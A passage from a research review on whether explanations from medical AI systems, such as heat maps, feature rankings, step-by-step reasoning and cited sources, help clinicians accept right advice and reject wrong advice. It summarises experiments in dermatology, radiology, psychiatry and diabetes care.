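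Clinicians' attitudes changed much more. Compared with the second round, their confidence in their own diagnoses rose by about 12% and their trust in the AI's decisions by about 18%. They also agreed with the AI slightly more often, in 79.5% of cases instead of 77.1%. When the AI was wrong, agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%, although chance could explain that difference.

Greater confidence is not a benefit in itself. A dermatologist who is more certain but no more accurate might be less inclined to ask a colleague or take a biopsy. Chanda and colleagues argue that trust and confidence could encourage doctors to adopt AI systems, which is plausible, and the AI's diagnosis did help the doctors here. But that would be a reason to use explanations to encourage adoption. It wouldn't show that explanations help doctors judge the system's advice.

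Some of the added trust may have arisen because the AI's reasons matched the clinicians' own. In the first round, the clinicians had marked the features behind their own diagnoses. When they and the AI both diagnosed melanoma, clinicians trusted the AI somewhat more if it named the same features (a correlation of 0.23). This positive relationship did not appear for moles, where the AI often gave a reason that many clinicians disagreed with.

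Explanations can lower trust too. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024) asked 20 radiologists in the Netherlands to assess seven CT scans for lung nodules, small spots that may be cancer. They first assessed each scan alone and could revise their assessment after seeing the AI's findings. Half saw the nodules the AI had detected, whether it classed them as malignant, and its confidence. The other half also saw each nodule's size, solidity, edges and location as an explanation.

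The radiologists changed the number of nodules they reported in 27 of 140 assessments, their estimate of cancer risk in 32 and their follow-up advice in 12. Those who saw explanations did not differ significantly from those who did not on any of these measures, but trust fell significantly only in the group that saw explanations. Some radiologists had noticed that the AI gave different cancer probabilities to nodules with similar descriptions, and the explanations did not show why.

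Their suspicion was reasonable, and the experiment's design made it likely. Two expert radiologists wrote the nodule descriptions, while the AI calculated its probabilities from the scans, so the explanations did not necessarily reflect how the AI reached its output. The participants did not know this, but some compared several nodules and noticed that the reasons did not fit the output, which they could not have noticed from a single case.

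### Experiments in which explanations changed decisions

The best evidence that an explanation can help specialists more than a recommendation alone comes from a second melanoma experiment. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2024) tested an improved version of the system on 76 dermatologists in 2023 and 2024. Each diagnosed 16 images with the AI's diagnosis alone, and later the same 16 with the explanation added. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013), or a little under half an additional correct diagnosis per dermatologist.

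All the dermatologists saw the explained version second, so practice or a second look at the lesions could have produced some of the gain. Chanda and colleagues cite research showing that dermatologists are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before, so memory is a less likely cause, but the dermatologists could still have become better at the task or more used to the system. Practice probably has little effect, because the first melanoma experiment used the same order and accuracy rose by less than one point. A group that saw the plain diagnosis twice would have shown how much of the gain came from repetition.

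The gain also does not show that the dermatologists were checking the AI's reasons. The AI's balanced accuracy was 86.5% on its main test images, so they could have improved just by deferring to it more often. In the 753 cases in the eye-movement analysis, they agreed with the AI 644 times without explanations and 658 times with them. In the first experiment, the features on the screen determined the diagnosis by a fixed rule, but the new system predicted the features and the diagnosis separately. Its explanations were therefore, if anything, less faithful than the earlier ones, which had produced no clear gain.

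Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons why the second result was better. The AI was more accurate, the dermatologists did not have to rate their confidence and trust, and the system showed only its most confident explanation instead of all its explanations. Any of these could have mattered, but they all changed at once. The two experiments may not disagree, because, judging from the p-values, a true gain of about two points would be compatible with both.

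Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022) found a much larger effect in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*. They recruited 28 health workers online, including 20 nurses and only 5 doctors, to estimate patients' chances of a heart attack from their past diagnoses. Each participant judged one patient with the AI's prediction alone and a similar patient with the prediction and an explanation, and the order varied between participants. The explanation highlighted the past diagnoses that most influenced the AI's prediction, as well as missing ones that would have changed it.

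The median weight of advice, which measures how far participants moved from their first estimate toward the AI's prediction, was 0 without the explanation and 0.31 with it (p = 0.002). The AI's prediction counted as 100%, so a nurse who first put the risk at 40% and gave the advice a weight of 0.31 would finish at about 59%. Trust, confidence and willingness to use the system did not differ significantly between the two versions. The explanation influenced participants even though many were dissatisfied with it, and one doctor said that it made the decision longer and more arduous. In the 2022 melanoma experiment, by contrast, trust rose but accuracy hardly changed.

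All the advice in this experiment was correct, so moving towards it was always an improvement. The result therefore fits the checking and persuasion views equally well. How far the result applies to doctors is also uncertain, because only five took part and each participant judged one patient per version.

Explanations may also make decisions worse. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, gave 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, breast ultrasound images and advice from an AI that was 81% accurate. The clinicians judged ten images per round, and the display became more detailed each round. With only the AI's classification (healthy, benign or malignant), their accuracy was about 74%. Adding a probability for each class made almost no difference. Adding the tumour's estimated location lowered accuracy by about seven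 percentage points compared with the classification alone, and accuracy stayed about as low when the display also separated high-confidence from low-confidence areas.

Rezaeian and colleagues conclude that designers should be cautious about adding explanations. The most detailed display was harder to understand and slowed clinicians down. But this does not explain the drop in the previous round, when the tumour's location was first shown, because neither understanding nor speed was significantly worse in that round. Clinicians also agreed with the AI about as much in that round as when they saw only its classification. The rounds came in a fixed order, so fatigue could have contributed to the drop, as could harder images or more mistakes by the AI. The result is a reason not to assume that more detail is harmless, but it is weak evidence that showing a tumour's location misleads clinicians.

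Different kinds of explanation can also have different effects. In a 2022 online experiment, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, read chest X-rays with simulated AI advice. Some saw a local explanation, a box around the part of the X-ray that supported the diagnosis. Others saw a global explanation, a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison. When the advice was right, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with comparison images. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians also accepted advice faster with boxes, whether it was right or wrong, but did not rate it as significantly more useful.

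No group in that experiment saw the advice without an explanation, so the boxes may have helped, the comparison images may have hindered, or both. Radiologists drew the boxes and chose the images to imitate a good AI system, so a real system with less precise boxes might do worse.

### Why the results differ

Whether an explanation adds anything depends partly on its format. A box can direct a radiologist to a faint fracture, which she can then judge for herself. An example X-ray of a typical fracture doesn't show her where to look on this patient's film. A badly placed mark doesn't help either. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which ten radiologists rated heat maps for prostate MRI poorly, mainly because the maps highlighted the wrong places. In another study, seven radiologists scored prostate scans more accurately with an interactive system that explained its results in terms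 of clinical features. The studies are small and differ in other ways, but they suggest that the radiologists disliked the heat maps rather than explanations in general.

Ud Din and colleagues conclude that explanations based on examples, including counterfactuals, affect clinical decisions more than heat maps do, but their evidence is weak. The largest experiment they cite randomly assigned 118 people to see counterfactuals or one of two kinds of heat map. Those who saw counterfactuals scored higher on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants were not experts, and none of those outcomes shows whether a clinician would make a better diagnosis.

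Whether an explanation helps also depends on the task. In image diagnosis, it can point to evidence that the doctor missed, and she can often recognise the answer once she sees it. In the sepsis experiment, a doctor already knew that blood pressure was important. Learning that it had influenced the AI would not have helped her understand why the patient needed 90 ml of fluid an hour rather than 60, because feature importance does not show how to work out the right dose from blood pressure.

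An explanation can add correct answers only where the clinician would still have been wrong after seeing the recommendation. In the chest X-ray experiment, when the AI correctly identified a collapsed right lung, 97% of physicians were right with either kind of explanation. When it correctly identified a rib fracture, 64% were right with a box and only 46% with a comparison image. The health workers in the heart attack experiment also had plenty of room to improve, because at least half of them had not changed their judgments at all after seeing the prediction alone.

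Explanations can add little even when clinicians have room to improve. In the first melanoma experiment, clinicians given the AI's diagnosis had a balanced accuracy of 72.3%, while the AI had 81% on the set of images from which theirs came. They could have gained almost nine points by always following the AI, but explanations improved their accuracy by less than one point.

Expertise may explain some of the variation, but the evidence conflicts. In the first melanoma experiment, clinicians with more experience examining magnified skin images gained slightly more from explanations, but the second experiment showed no such relationship. With chest X-rays, by contrast, Gaube and colleagues found that explanations helped non-radiologist physicians but not radiologists.

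Many of these experiments were too small to detect a modest benefit. Ewals and colleagues designed theirs to detect a difference as large as 30% versus 10% in how often radiologists used the AI's advice. In the second melanoma experiment, 25 of the 76 dermatologists took part on site with a dedicated eye tracker. Their accuracy rose by 2.3 points, close to the overall gain of 2.8, but the rise was not statistically significant. A group that small had less than a one in three chance of detecting a gain of 2.8 points.

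Based on the spread of results in that experiment, another of the same design would need roughly 90 dermatologists to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 2.8 points, about 180 for a gain of two points, and over 700 for a gain of one point. The neurosurgeon experiment had 35 participants, so it could easily have missed a gain of two points.

This evidence supports the redundancy view fairly strongly against claims of large benefits, but only weakly against claims of small ones. The first melanoma experiment was precise enough to make an average gain of five points unlikely for that system and those clinicians. A gain of two points remains possible, and because melanoma is so dangerous, that could justify an explanation that takes a few seconds to read, as long as clinicians did not also miss more cancers when the AI was wrong.

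## Whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice

Experiments with deliberately wrong advice provide little evidence that explanations expose an AI's mistakes. If they did, they could be worth showing even when they hardly change average accuracy. In a study of 457 participants, heat maps did not measurably reduce the harm that faulty models did to hospital clinicians' decisions. In an experiment with medical students, written explanations made wrong advice more harmful.

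### Biased models with revealing heat maps

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the hospital experiment in JAMA in 2023. Physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part online between April 2022 and January 2023. Each read nine vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can no longer take in enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. The vignettes gave symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinicians judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were causes.

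The first two vignettes had no AI advice and served as a baseline. The next six included a model's estimate for each diagnosis. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps as well and 231 to see only the estimates. In three of those six vignettes, the model was deliberately biased. The trial's registration, the University of Michigan's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, describes three biased models. One always rated heart failure as highly likely if the patient's body mass index was 30 or more. Another did the same for pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older, and the third for COPD if the X-ray had gone through a certain image filter. Each clinician saw only one of these biases, and the estimates for the other two diagnoses were normal.

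The heat maps should have exposed the models' faults. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows two examples for pneumonia. The standard model's map covers part of a lung, whereas the biased model's map highlights bones. The researchers had trained the biased model to predict age, and bone density falls with age. Pneumonia is a lung infection, so a pneumonia score based on bone density makes no sense. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team thought the maps were obvious and expected participants to stop relying on the model when they saw them.

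Baseline accuracy was 73.0%. With the standard model, it rose by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 points with them. With the biased models, it fell by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 points with them. Heat maps therefore reduced the loss by about 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval: 2.7 points more loss to 7.2 points less). They could have prevented more than half of the loss, but they are very unlikely to have prevented all of it.

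This result counts against a strong checking view, but it does not support the persuasion view either, because the maps did not make the biased advice more harmful. The experiment cannot be used to calculate an RSR, because the clinicians never diagnosed the same patient both without and with the advice. Most of the loss came from lower specificity, as clinicians more often diagnosed a disease the patient did not have. This would be expected if they followed the models, whose only possible error was to overpredict disease.

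Many participants may not have known what to look for. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% were unaware that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics, and only 31.6% had used clinical decision support before. A doctor who doesn't know that a model can mistake old age for disease has little reason to treat highlighted bones as a warning.

### Written reasons that made wrong advice worse

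Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, gave advice from the language model GPT-4o to 257 medical students in their clinical years at a teaching hospital in Wuhan. Each student worked through 15 exam-style cases, making 3,855 decisions in total across the study. For each case, students assigned probabilities to five possible answers, saw the advice with or without a written explanation, and then assigned the probabilities again. They earned more money for putting more probability on the right answer, and their accuracy also raised a donation to patients.

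In the 73% of cases where GPT-4o was right, explanations raised the average probability given to the right answer by 6.3 points, from 87.4% to 93.7%. When GPT-4o was wrong, explanations lowered it by 4.9 points, from 14.3% to 9.4%. Explanations improved accuracy by 3.3 points overall because the advice was usually right.

The trade-off is clearer when students are grouped by their first answers. Among students who started out wrong and then received right advice, explanations raised the final probability they gave the right answer from 74.6% to 88.4%. Among those who started out right and then received wrong advice, explanations lowered it from 35.7% to 21.3%. These measures are closely related to RAIR and RSR, and they changed as the persuasion view predicts. Wrong advice was already very persuasive without an explanation, since students who started out right ended with only about a third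 of their probability on the right answer.

Clinicians also became more certain of their mistakes when wrong advice came with an explanation. Khanna and colleagues measured certainty by adding up the squares of the five probabilities, which gives 0.2 for someone with no idea and 1 for someone who is sure. After wrong advice, average certainty was 0.840 without an explanation and 0.886 with one.

### The Bayesian account

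Khanna and colleagues explain these results with Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to revise a probability after new evidence. Let *p* be the probability that a student first gives to the answer the AI then recommends, and let *μ* be the share of cases in which the AI is right. If the AI's errors are spread evenly over the other four answers, the student should end at

new probability = *pμ* ÷ [*pμ* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *μ*)/4]

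Khanna and colleagues used the students' answers to calculate how accurate the AI would have to be to justify them. For example, if a student thinks pneumonia is 30% likely and an AI with 73% accuracy recommends that diagnosis, she should raise her estimate to 82%. If she raises it to 93%, she is treating the AI as if it were about 88% accurate.

The students acted as if the AI were more accurate than its true 73%, with or without explanations. When its advice was right, they treated it as 88.2% accurate with explanations and 83.9% accurate without them. When its advice was wrong, the figures were 79.2% and 75.8%, so explanations added only about four points in the first case and three in the second. The paper's headline claim that people treat explained AI as 15.2 points more accurate than it is comes from the 88.2% figure, and most of that excess was present without explanations.

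In the formula, an explanation multiplies *pμ* by a persuasiveness factor that is the same on average for right and wrong advice. Khanna and colleagues assume this because a language model can write fluent reasons for any diagnosis. *AI Transparency Paradox*, an earlier, undated version of the work by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, contrasts this with research on people who give each other financial advice, which found that they tend to give richer explanations for right answers than for wrong ones. This helps the listener tell right answers from wrong ones. If an AI's explanations are equally rich for both, the listener loses that cue.

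The account is too strict in one respect, because it assumes that explanations contain no medical evidence. A student who had forgotten a drug interaction and reads about it in the explanation should change their answer more than the formula allows. Some of the apparent overreliance could therefore be learning. But this does not justify the students' reliance on wrong advice, because their answers got worse when the advice was wrong.

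### How much weight the student results can bear

Both versions of the paper report effects in the same direction, but the exact sizes are uncertain. The earlier version reports a gain of 4.3 points when the AI was right, a loss of 4.6 when it was wrong, and a net gain of 3.2, although its own figures imply about 1.9. The later version's figures add up. The earlier version reports a 14.4-point loss from wrong advice among students who were unsure at the start, while the later one reports that loss among students whose first answer was right.

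Medical students also know less than specialists, so they have less knowledge to check an explanation against. Among the students, though, knowing more did not clearly protect against wrong advice. Students with above-average accuracy but below-average confidence lost 12.4 points when wrong advice came with an explanation, while the less accurate students lost between 3 and 4. The effect of competence was not statistically significant, but it is consistent with the persuasion view, because people who are usually right have more right answers to lose.

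Khanna and colleagues suggest showing explanations only to less competent users. They estimate that this would produce a gain of 4.7 points, compared with 3.3 for showing explanations to everyone. However, the 4.7 appears to be the gain among only the half of users who would see explanations. Averaged over all users, the gain would be about 2.3 points, which is less than the gain from showing explanations to everyone.

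Some experiments with qualified doctors also found that explanations can lead them to accept wrong advice. *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024) reports that explanations helped radiologists assess lung nodules when the model was right, but could convince them of its prediction when it was wrong. The radiologists saw a single flat slice instead of the full scan they normally scroll through, so they couldn't check the prediction as they usually would. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students read chest X-rays with written explanations, visual ones, both or neither. Written explanations led to overreliance. Explanations that described the X-ray accurately also misled participants into agreeing with wrong diagnoses.

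### Antidepressants and a placebo explanation

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, tested whether explanations need any content to be persuasive. In August 2019 they recruited 220 US clinicians, 89% of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. The researchers wrote the "AI" recommendations and made one in three wrong. Five experts had rated every drug for every patient as a poor (0), fair (0.5) or best (1) choice, and each participant's score was the rating of the drug they chose.

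Some recommendations came with no explanation. Others came with a placebo explanation, which was only a statement that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnosis codes. The other explanations either listed four features of the patient's history or gave relevant prescribing rules, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia. Without any advice, the clinicians scored 0.357 on average.

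| Explanation | Average score after right advice | Average score after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Patient features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians scored significantly lower after wrong advice with patient features than with no advice at all, a result that Jacobs and colleagues highlight. But testing whether the features made wrong advice more harmful requires comparing wrong advice with and without them. Those scores were 0.262 and 0.298, and their confidence intervals overlap widely. Among the explanations given with wrong advice, prescribing rules, which a psychiatrist can check against the patient's history, had the best score. The checking view would predict this, but the difference could also be due to chance.

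Clinicians who saw the placebo explanation did no better after right advice than with no advice, and no worse after wrong advice than those who saw no explanation. These results don't support the idea that any reason at all will persuade clinicians. However, these clinicians seem to have paid little attention to the advice in general, so there was little reliance for an explanation to change.

### Insulin doses with shuffled reasons

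In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) changed the explanations but not the advice. Their system recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes and lists the ten strongest influences on each dose. In the main test, eight clinicians set doses for 40 cases. Their average error, measured against an expert panel, was 1.14 units alone, 1.01 with the recommended dose, and 0.89 with the dose and its explanation. The improvement from adding the explanation was not significant.

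For ten cases, He and colleagues then shuffled the explanations so that they paired factors with the wrong effects. For example, a high glucose reading might have appeared as a reason to give less insulin. Experts checked that none of the shuffled reasons could be right even for a rare patient, and nobody told the clinicians about the shuffling. The benefit of the explanations shrank and in some cases reversed, especially for the four junior clinicians.

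The clinicians must have read the explanations, or shuffled ones would have worked as well as real ones. But the result does not show that bad reasons make people accept bad doses, because the doses were the system's usual ones. Some clinicians may have believed the false reasons and adjusted the dose to fit them, while others may have noticed that the reasons were absurd and distrusted a dose that happened to be good. He and colleagues' benefit score also combines accuracy with confidence, so part of the drop could be justified doubt. With eight clinicians and ten cases, the experiment can't separate these possibilities.

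### Why errors stay hidden

A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a model's diagnosis but not how the model interpreted them, so the same map can accompany a right diagnosis or a wrong one. For example, haziness at the base of the lungs can be fluid from heart failure or an infection, and a model may highlight it whether or not it confuses the two.

Feature importance has the same weakness. Brankovic and colleagues note that the variables that contribute most to a model's right predictions may also contribute most to its wrong ones. They advise developers to compare many right and wrong predictions by how often each variable ranks first in importance and by its typical values. A clinician who sees only one patient's list of variables can't make that comparison.

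Readers also supply their own reasons for what an explanation highlights, as Ghassemi and colleagues warned. This may be why the bone-density maps failed. A clinician who sees colour over the spine might think the model has found pneumonia in the lung behind the heart, where it is easy to miss on an X-ray. A coloured patch conveys very little, but Jabbour said that the clinician "has to understand what the explanation is communicating".

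Those maps at least reflected what the biased model was using. Clinicians could not have noticed the bias from an unfaithful map, which can look just as sensible as a faithful one.

### Tests of heat-map faithfulness

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, introduced two tests that researchers still use. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, all at once or layer by layer, and draws the heat map again. Random weights contain nothing learned from the images, so a map that hardly changes cannot be showing what the trained network learned. The second test trains a new network on the same images with shuffled labels, so that "pneumonia" is attached to X-rays at random. Its maps should also differ from those of the network trained on the correct labels.

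Guided Backpropagation and its variants, which are widely used, failed both tests. Their maps barely changed and looked very much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without a trained model. On a chest X-ray, an edge detector would trace the ribs and the border of the heart, and a reader could easily mistake the result for anatomical insight. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that looking at a map is a poor way to judge whether it depends on the model. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with Guided Backpropagation, also failed, while plain Grad-CAM passed.

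*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results of these checks depend on the images used. If a picture contains only one object, even a random network's map may highlight it, because there is nothing else to highlight. The follow-up therefore used pictures with two objects, such as a shape and a digit, with one network trained to name the shape and another to name the digit. Maps from the methods tested highlighted the object the network was trained to name and differed visibly from a random network's maps. This reversed some of the 2018 findings, but not the basic principle that a map cannot explain a model it does not depend on.

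A 2024 technical review, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, still presents both randomization tests as a remedy for methods that score well on other measures even though their maps don't depend on the model. Passing the tests shows only that a map depends on the model. The map could still be wrong, and for most real images nobody knows what the right map would be. The two-object test comes closer to what a doctor needs to know, such as whether a pneumonia score came from the lung or the spine.

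### Poor explanations and untrained users

Defenders of explanations can object that these experiments gave crude explanations to people who had never learned to interpret them. According to Healthcare Dive, Jabbour and colleagues themselves suggest that clinicians may need to understand AI better and practise more with explanations, and that text might describe a model's behaviour better than images do.

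This is a strong objection, because trained analysts have used explanation methods to find such faults, including the COVID-19 models' reliance on X-ray markers. Abgrall and colleagues want clinicians to help monitor AI models throughout their use, much as they report drug side effects. An analyst can see that the explanations highlight the bones in one elderly patient after another. But Jabbour's participants saw only three vignettes from a biased model, mixed with three from a standard one, and no one had told them that a model might be faulty.

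The suggestion about text is less convincing, because written explanations increased overreliance in both the Wuhan experiment and the chest X-ray experiment with 85 doctors and students. But those explanations gave reasons for a diagnosis. A sentence that describes the model's behaviour, such as "this score depends mainly on bone density", might work much better as a warning.

Training could also make clinicians reject good advice. In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not familiar with it at all. The more familiar clinicians were also more confident and less accurate. Self-rated familiarity is not the same as training, and other differences between the groups may explain the result. A fair test of whether training helps would teach some clinicians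 to recognize a biased model's explanation maps, then measure how much right and wrong advice they reject.

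## Written reasoning and citations from language models

Written reasoning from a language model improved radiologists' diagnoses in a 2025 experiment, but there is little sign that it helped them catch the model's mistakes. Dermatology physicians who thought a cited source supported the model's answer adopted that answer much more often, even when the answer was wrong.

A written explanation, unlike a heat map, contains claims that a doctor can check. One case in the radiology experiment involved a 59-year-old woman with a painful eye that had been blind for years, a mass in the eye socket, and signs of cancer in her liver and spine. GPT-4 wrote a step-by-step explanation that ended with the correct diagnosis, a melanoma that had started in the eye and spread. Radiologists could compare each step with the scans and with what they knew about eye melanomas.

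But a written explanation can also be convincing when the answer is wrong. When the researchers asked GPT-4 for a ranked list of diagnoses for the same woman, it put metastatic carcinoma first, explaining that such cancers often spread to the liver and spine and that the mass near the eye could be another metastasis. A doctor who checked those statements one by one would find little to object to, but the list of five diagnoses did not include eye melanoma.

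Many researchers worry that fluent prose makes doctors more likely to accept wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. The experiment with medical students in Wuhan comes close to a direct test, but it compared written explanations with no explanations, not fluent text with clumsy text.

### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

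In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues recruited 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases online. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

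The researchers randomly assigned 24 radiologists to work without AI. The rest saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a plain answer (24 radiologists), a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each (30), or a chain-of-thought explanation, meaning step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis (23). The researchers did not correct GPT-4's errors.

Radiologists who saw chain-of-thought explanations scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI (95% confidence interval: 5.3 to 19.2). They also scored 7.2 points higher than those who saw plain answers (0.3 to 14.2), or about one and a half more correct cases out of 20. Compared with no AI, plain answers raised accuracy by 5.0 points and lists raised it by 2.5, but chance could explain either gain.

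The 7.2-point advantage fell to 7.0 points and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.081) after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for differences between the radiologists, such as experience and computer skills. The comparison also doesn't fully isolate the effect of an explanation, because many of the plain answers included a brief rationale. The plain answers averaged 63 words, compared with 189 for the chain-of-thought explanations. The experiment therefore mostly compared short explanations with long ones, and could have underestimated the effect of giving any reasons.

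### Did the reasoning help radiologists catch errors?

Spitzer and colleagues attribute the gain to radiologists judging better whether GPT-4 was right. If so, those who saw its reasoning should have followed its wrong diagnoses less often, but they did not. When GPT-4 was wrong, they gave the same diagnosis in 30.4% of decisions. Radiologists who saw plain answers did so in 25.0% of decisions when the brief rationale was sound and 30.6% when it was flawed.

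Part of the gain may simply have occurred because GPT-4 gave better answers when the researchers asked it to reason step by step. It was right in 16 of the 20 cases (80%) with chain-of-thought explanations and 15 (75%) with plain answers. Radiologists in the two groups therefore saw different advice as well as different explanations.

The published percentages are precise enough to reconstruct the numbers of decisions. GPT-4 was right and the radiologist agreed in about 340 of 460 decisions (73.9%) with chain-of-thought explanations, and in about 320 of 480 (66.7%) with plain answers. This 7.2-point difference accounts for the entire advantage of chain-of-thought explanations over plain answers. Up to 4.4 of those points could come from the one additional case that GPT-4 got right, and the other 2.8 from radiologists agreeing slightly more often with its right diagnoses (92% instead of 89%).

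Cases that GPT-4 got wrong therefore added about the same amount to both groups' scores. Each radiologist in the chain-of-thought group saw four such cases, compared with five in the other group, so the chain-of-thought group may have solved them at a slightly higher rate. But GPT-4 failed on different cases in the two groups, and some may have been easier than others.

Spitzer and colleagues also ran an analysis limited to cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in all three formats. Accuracy was 94.0% with chain-of-thought explanations and 89.6% with plain answers, which was not a significant difference. This is weak evidence against a benefit because, judging from the percentages, only eight cases qualified. Those cases were also fairly easy, since radiologists without AI got 77.6% right. Spitzer and colleagues note that this analysis leaves out the cases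 in which the AI's help mattered most.

The best evidence for their claim is a logistic regression on all the cases that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. After this adjustment, the odds of a right diagnosis were about 1.7 times as high with chain-of-thought explanations as with plain answers (coefficient 0.504, p = 0.016). The format therefore probably had an effect beyond any difference in how often GPT-4 was right. But the analysis combines cases with right and wrong advice, so it does not show that radiologists caught more errors. The odds would also rise if radiologists had become more willing to accept right advice.

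The adjustment may also make the longer format look better than it is, because that format gave GPT-4 more opportunities to make reasoning mistakes. The reconstructed counts imply that about half of its correct chain-of-thought diagnoses came with a flawed explanation, compared with 2 of 15 for plain answers. Adjusting for those flaws leaves any harm they caused out of the estimate.

Radiologists did not seem to react to the flaws. They agreed with a correct diagnosis 94.0% of the time when the chain-of-thought explanation was flawed and 90.8% when it was sound. Many may have recognised the diagnosis themselves, but if they had been using the reasoning to test it, flawed reasoning would probably have made them more hesitant. The researchers did not record the radiologists' own diagnoses before showing them GPT-4's, so nobody can calculate RAIR or RSR.

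The ranked lists did worse on this measure. Radiologists followed a wrong first-listed diagnosis in 63.3% of decisions when its explanation was sound and 80.0% when it was flawed. This counts somewhat against Fok and Weld's idea that people need to see the evidence for rival answers. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five makes doctors less likely to consider other diagnoses. However, the lists put the right diagnosis first in only 13 of 20 cases, and some of their errors may have been unusually plausible, such as "metastatic carcinoma" for a woman whose cancer had spread.

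According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations from a language model made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

### Citations that seem to support the answer

Doctors can check a citation by reading the source, which might make citations safer than reasoning. In 2026, Chanda and colleagues studied how physicians used the sources cited by CORA, their dermatology assistant. CORA gave its choice of answer and the passages it cited, but no reasoning. Each of the 46 physicians answered a question alone, saw CORA's answer and passages, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and then gave a final answer.

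The rise in accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% could have come from CORA's answers, its citations or a second chance to think, but the second chance probably explains little of it. In all 110 corrections, the physician adopted a right answer from CORA. In the 44 decisions where the physician's first answer and CORA's answer were both wrong, no physician found the right answer, though seeing a wrong answer from CORA may have discouraged some from looking further.

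Physicians' use of CORA depended strongly on whether they thought its citations supported its answer. The table covers the 219 decisions in which either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both.

| Physician's view of the citations | Adopted CORA's right answer (RAIR) | Kept own right answer when CORA was wrong (RSR) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
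| None supported it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 decisions when they saw support for a wrong answer, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no support. This resembles the trade-off that the persuasion view predicts.

But Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign citation support; each physician judged it after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who already doubted her own answer might have been more likely both to see support in a passage and to switch to CORA's answer. Some of CORA's wrong answers may also have been so plausible that physicians would have adopted them without any citation. Chanda and colleagues told physicians, with a reminder above every rating, to rate the passages independently of whether they thought CORA was right, but people may not be able to separate the two judgments. The table therefore cannot show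 that citations caused physicians to abandon right answers.

The RSR groups are also small. The 95% confidence interval for RSR is 17.2% to 52.6% with perceived support and 79.2% to 100% without it. The intervals do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but its true size is very uncertain.

The citations carried some useful information. Where three physicians had rated the same question, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them thought the citations supported its answer and 65.8% of the time when they did not. Physicians were therefore sensible to consider the citations, but they may have given them too much weight. Among the 75 decisions in the table without perceived support, CORA was right in 50, but physicians ended up right in only 40 because they rejected 33 of its right answers. Rejecting answers that seemed unsupported helped them avoid most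 of CORA's errors but also led to a lot of underreliance.

Physicians were right in 141 of these 219 decisions, and would have been right in 171 if they had always adopted CORA's answer. Always adopting the system's answer would be a poor rule if the system were less accurate, but the result shows that reading the sources did not help physicians judge whose answer was right well enough to outperform CORA.

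Chanda and colleagues had a language model highlight the relevant sentences in each passage so that physicians would not overlook them. They also hid the names of the guidelines and textbook. In ordinary use, a doctor might be more easily persuaded by a passage from a respected guideline, or might not open the source at all. The researchers propose an experiment that could show whether apparent support changes physicians' decisions. It would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or only share their topic, and would also include answers without citations.

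### Deliberate errors in advice to trained physicians

Doctors might resist wrong advice better if they had learned how language models fail. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using language models and evaluating their output. Between June and August 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and ordinary medical resources.

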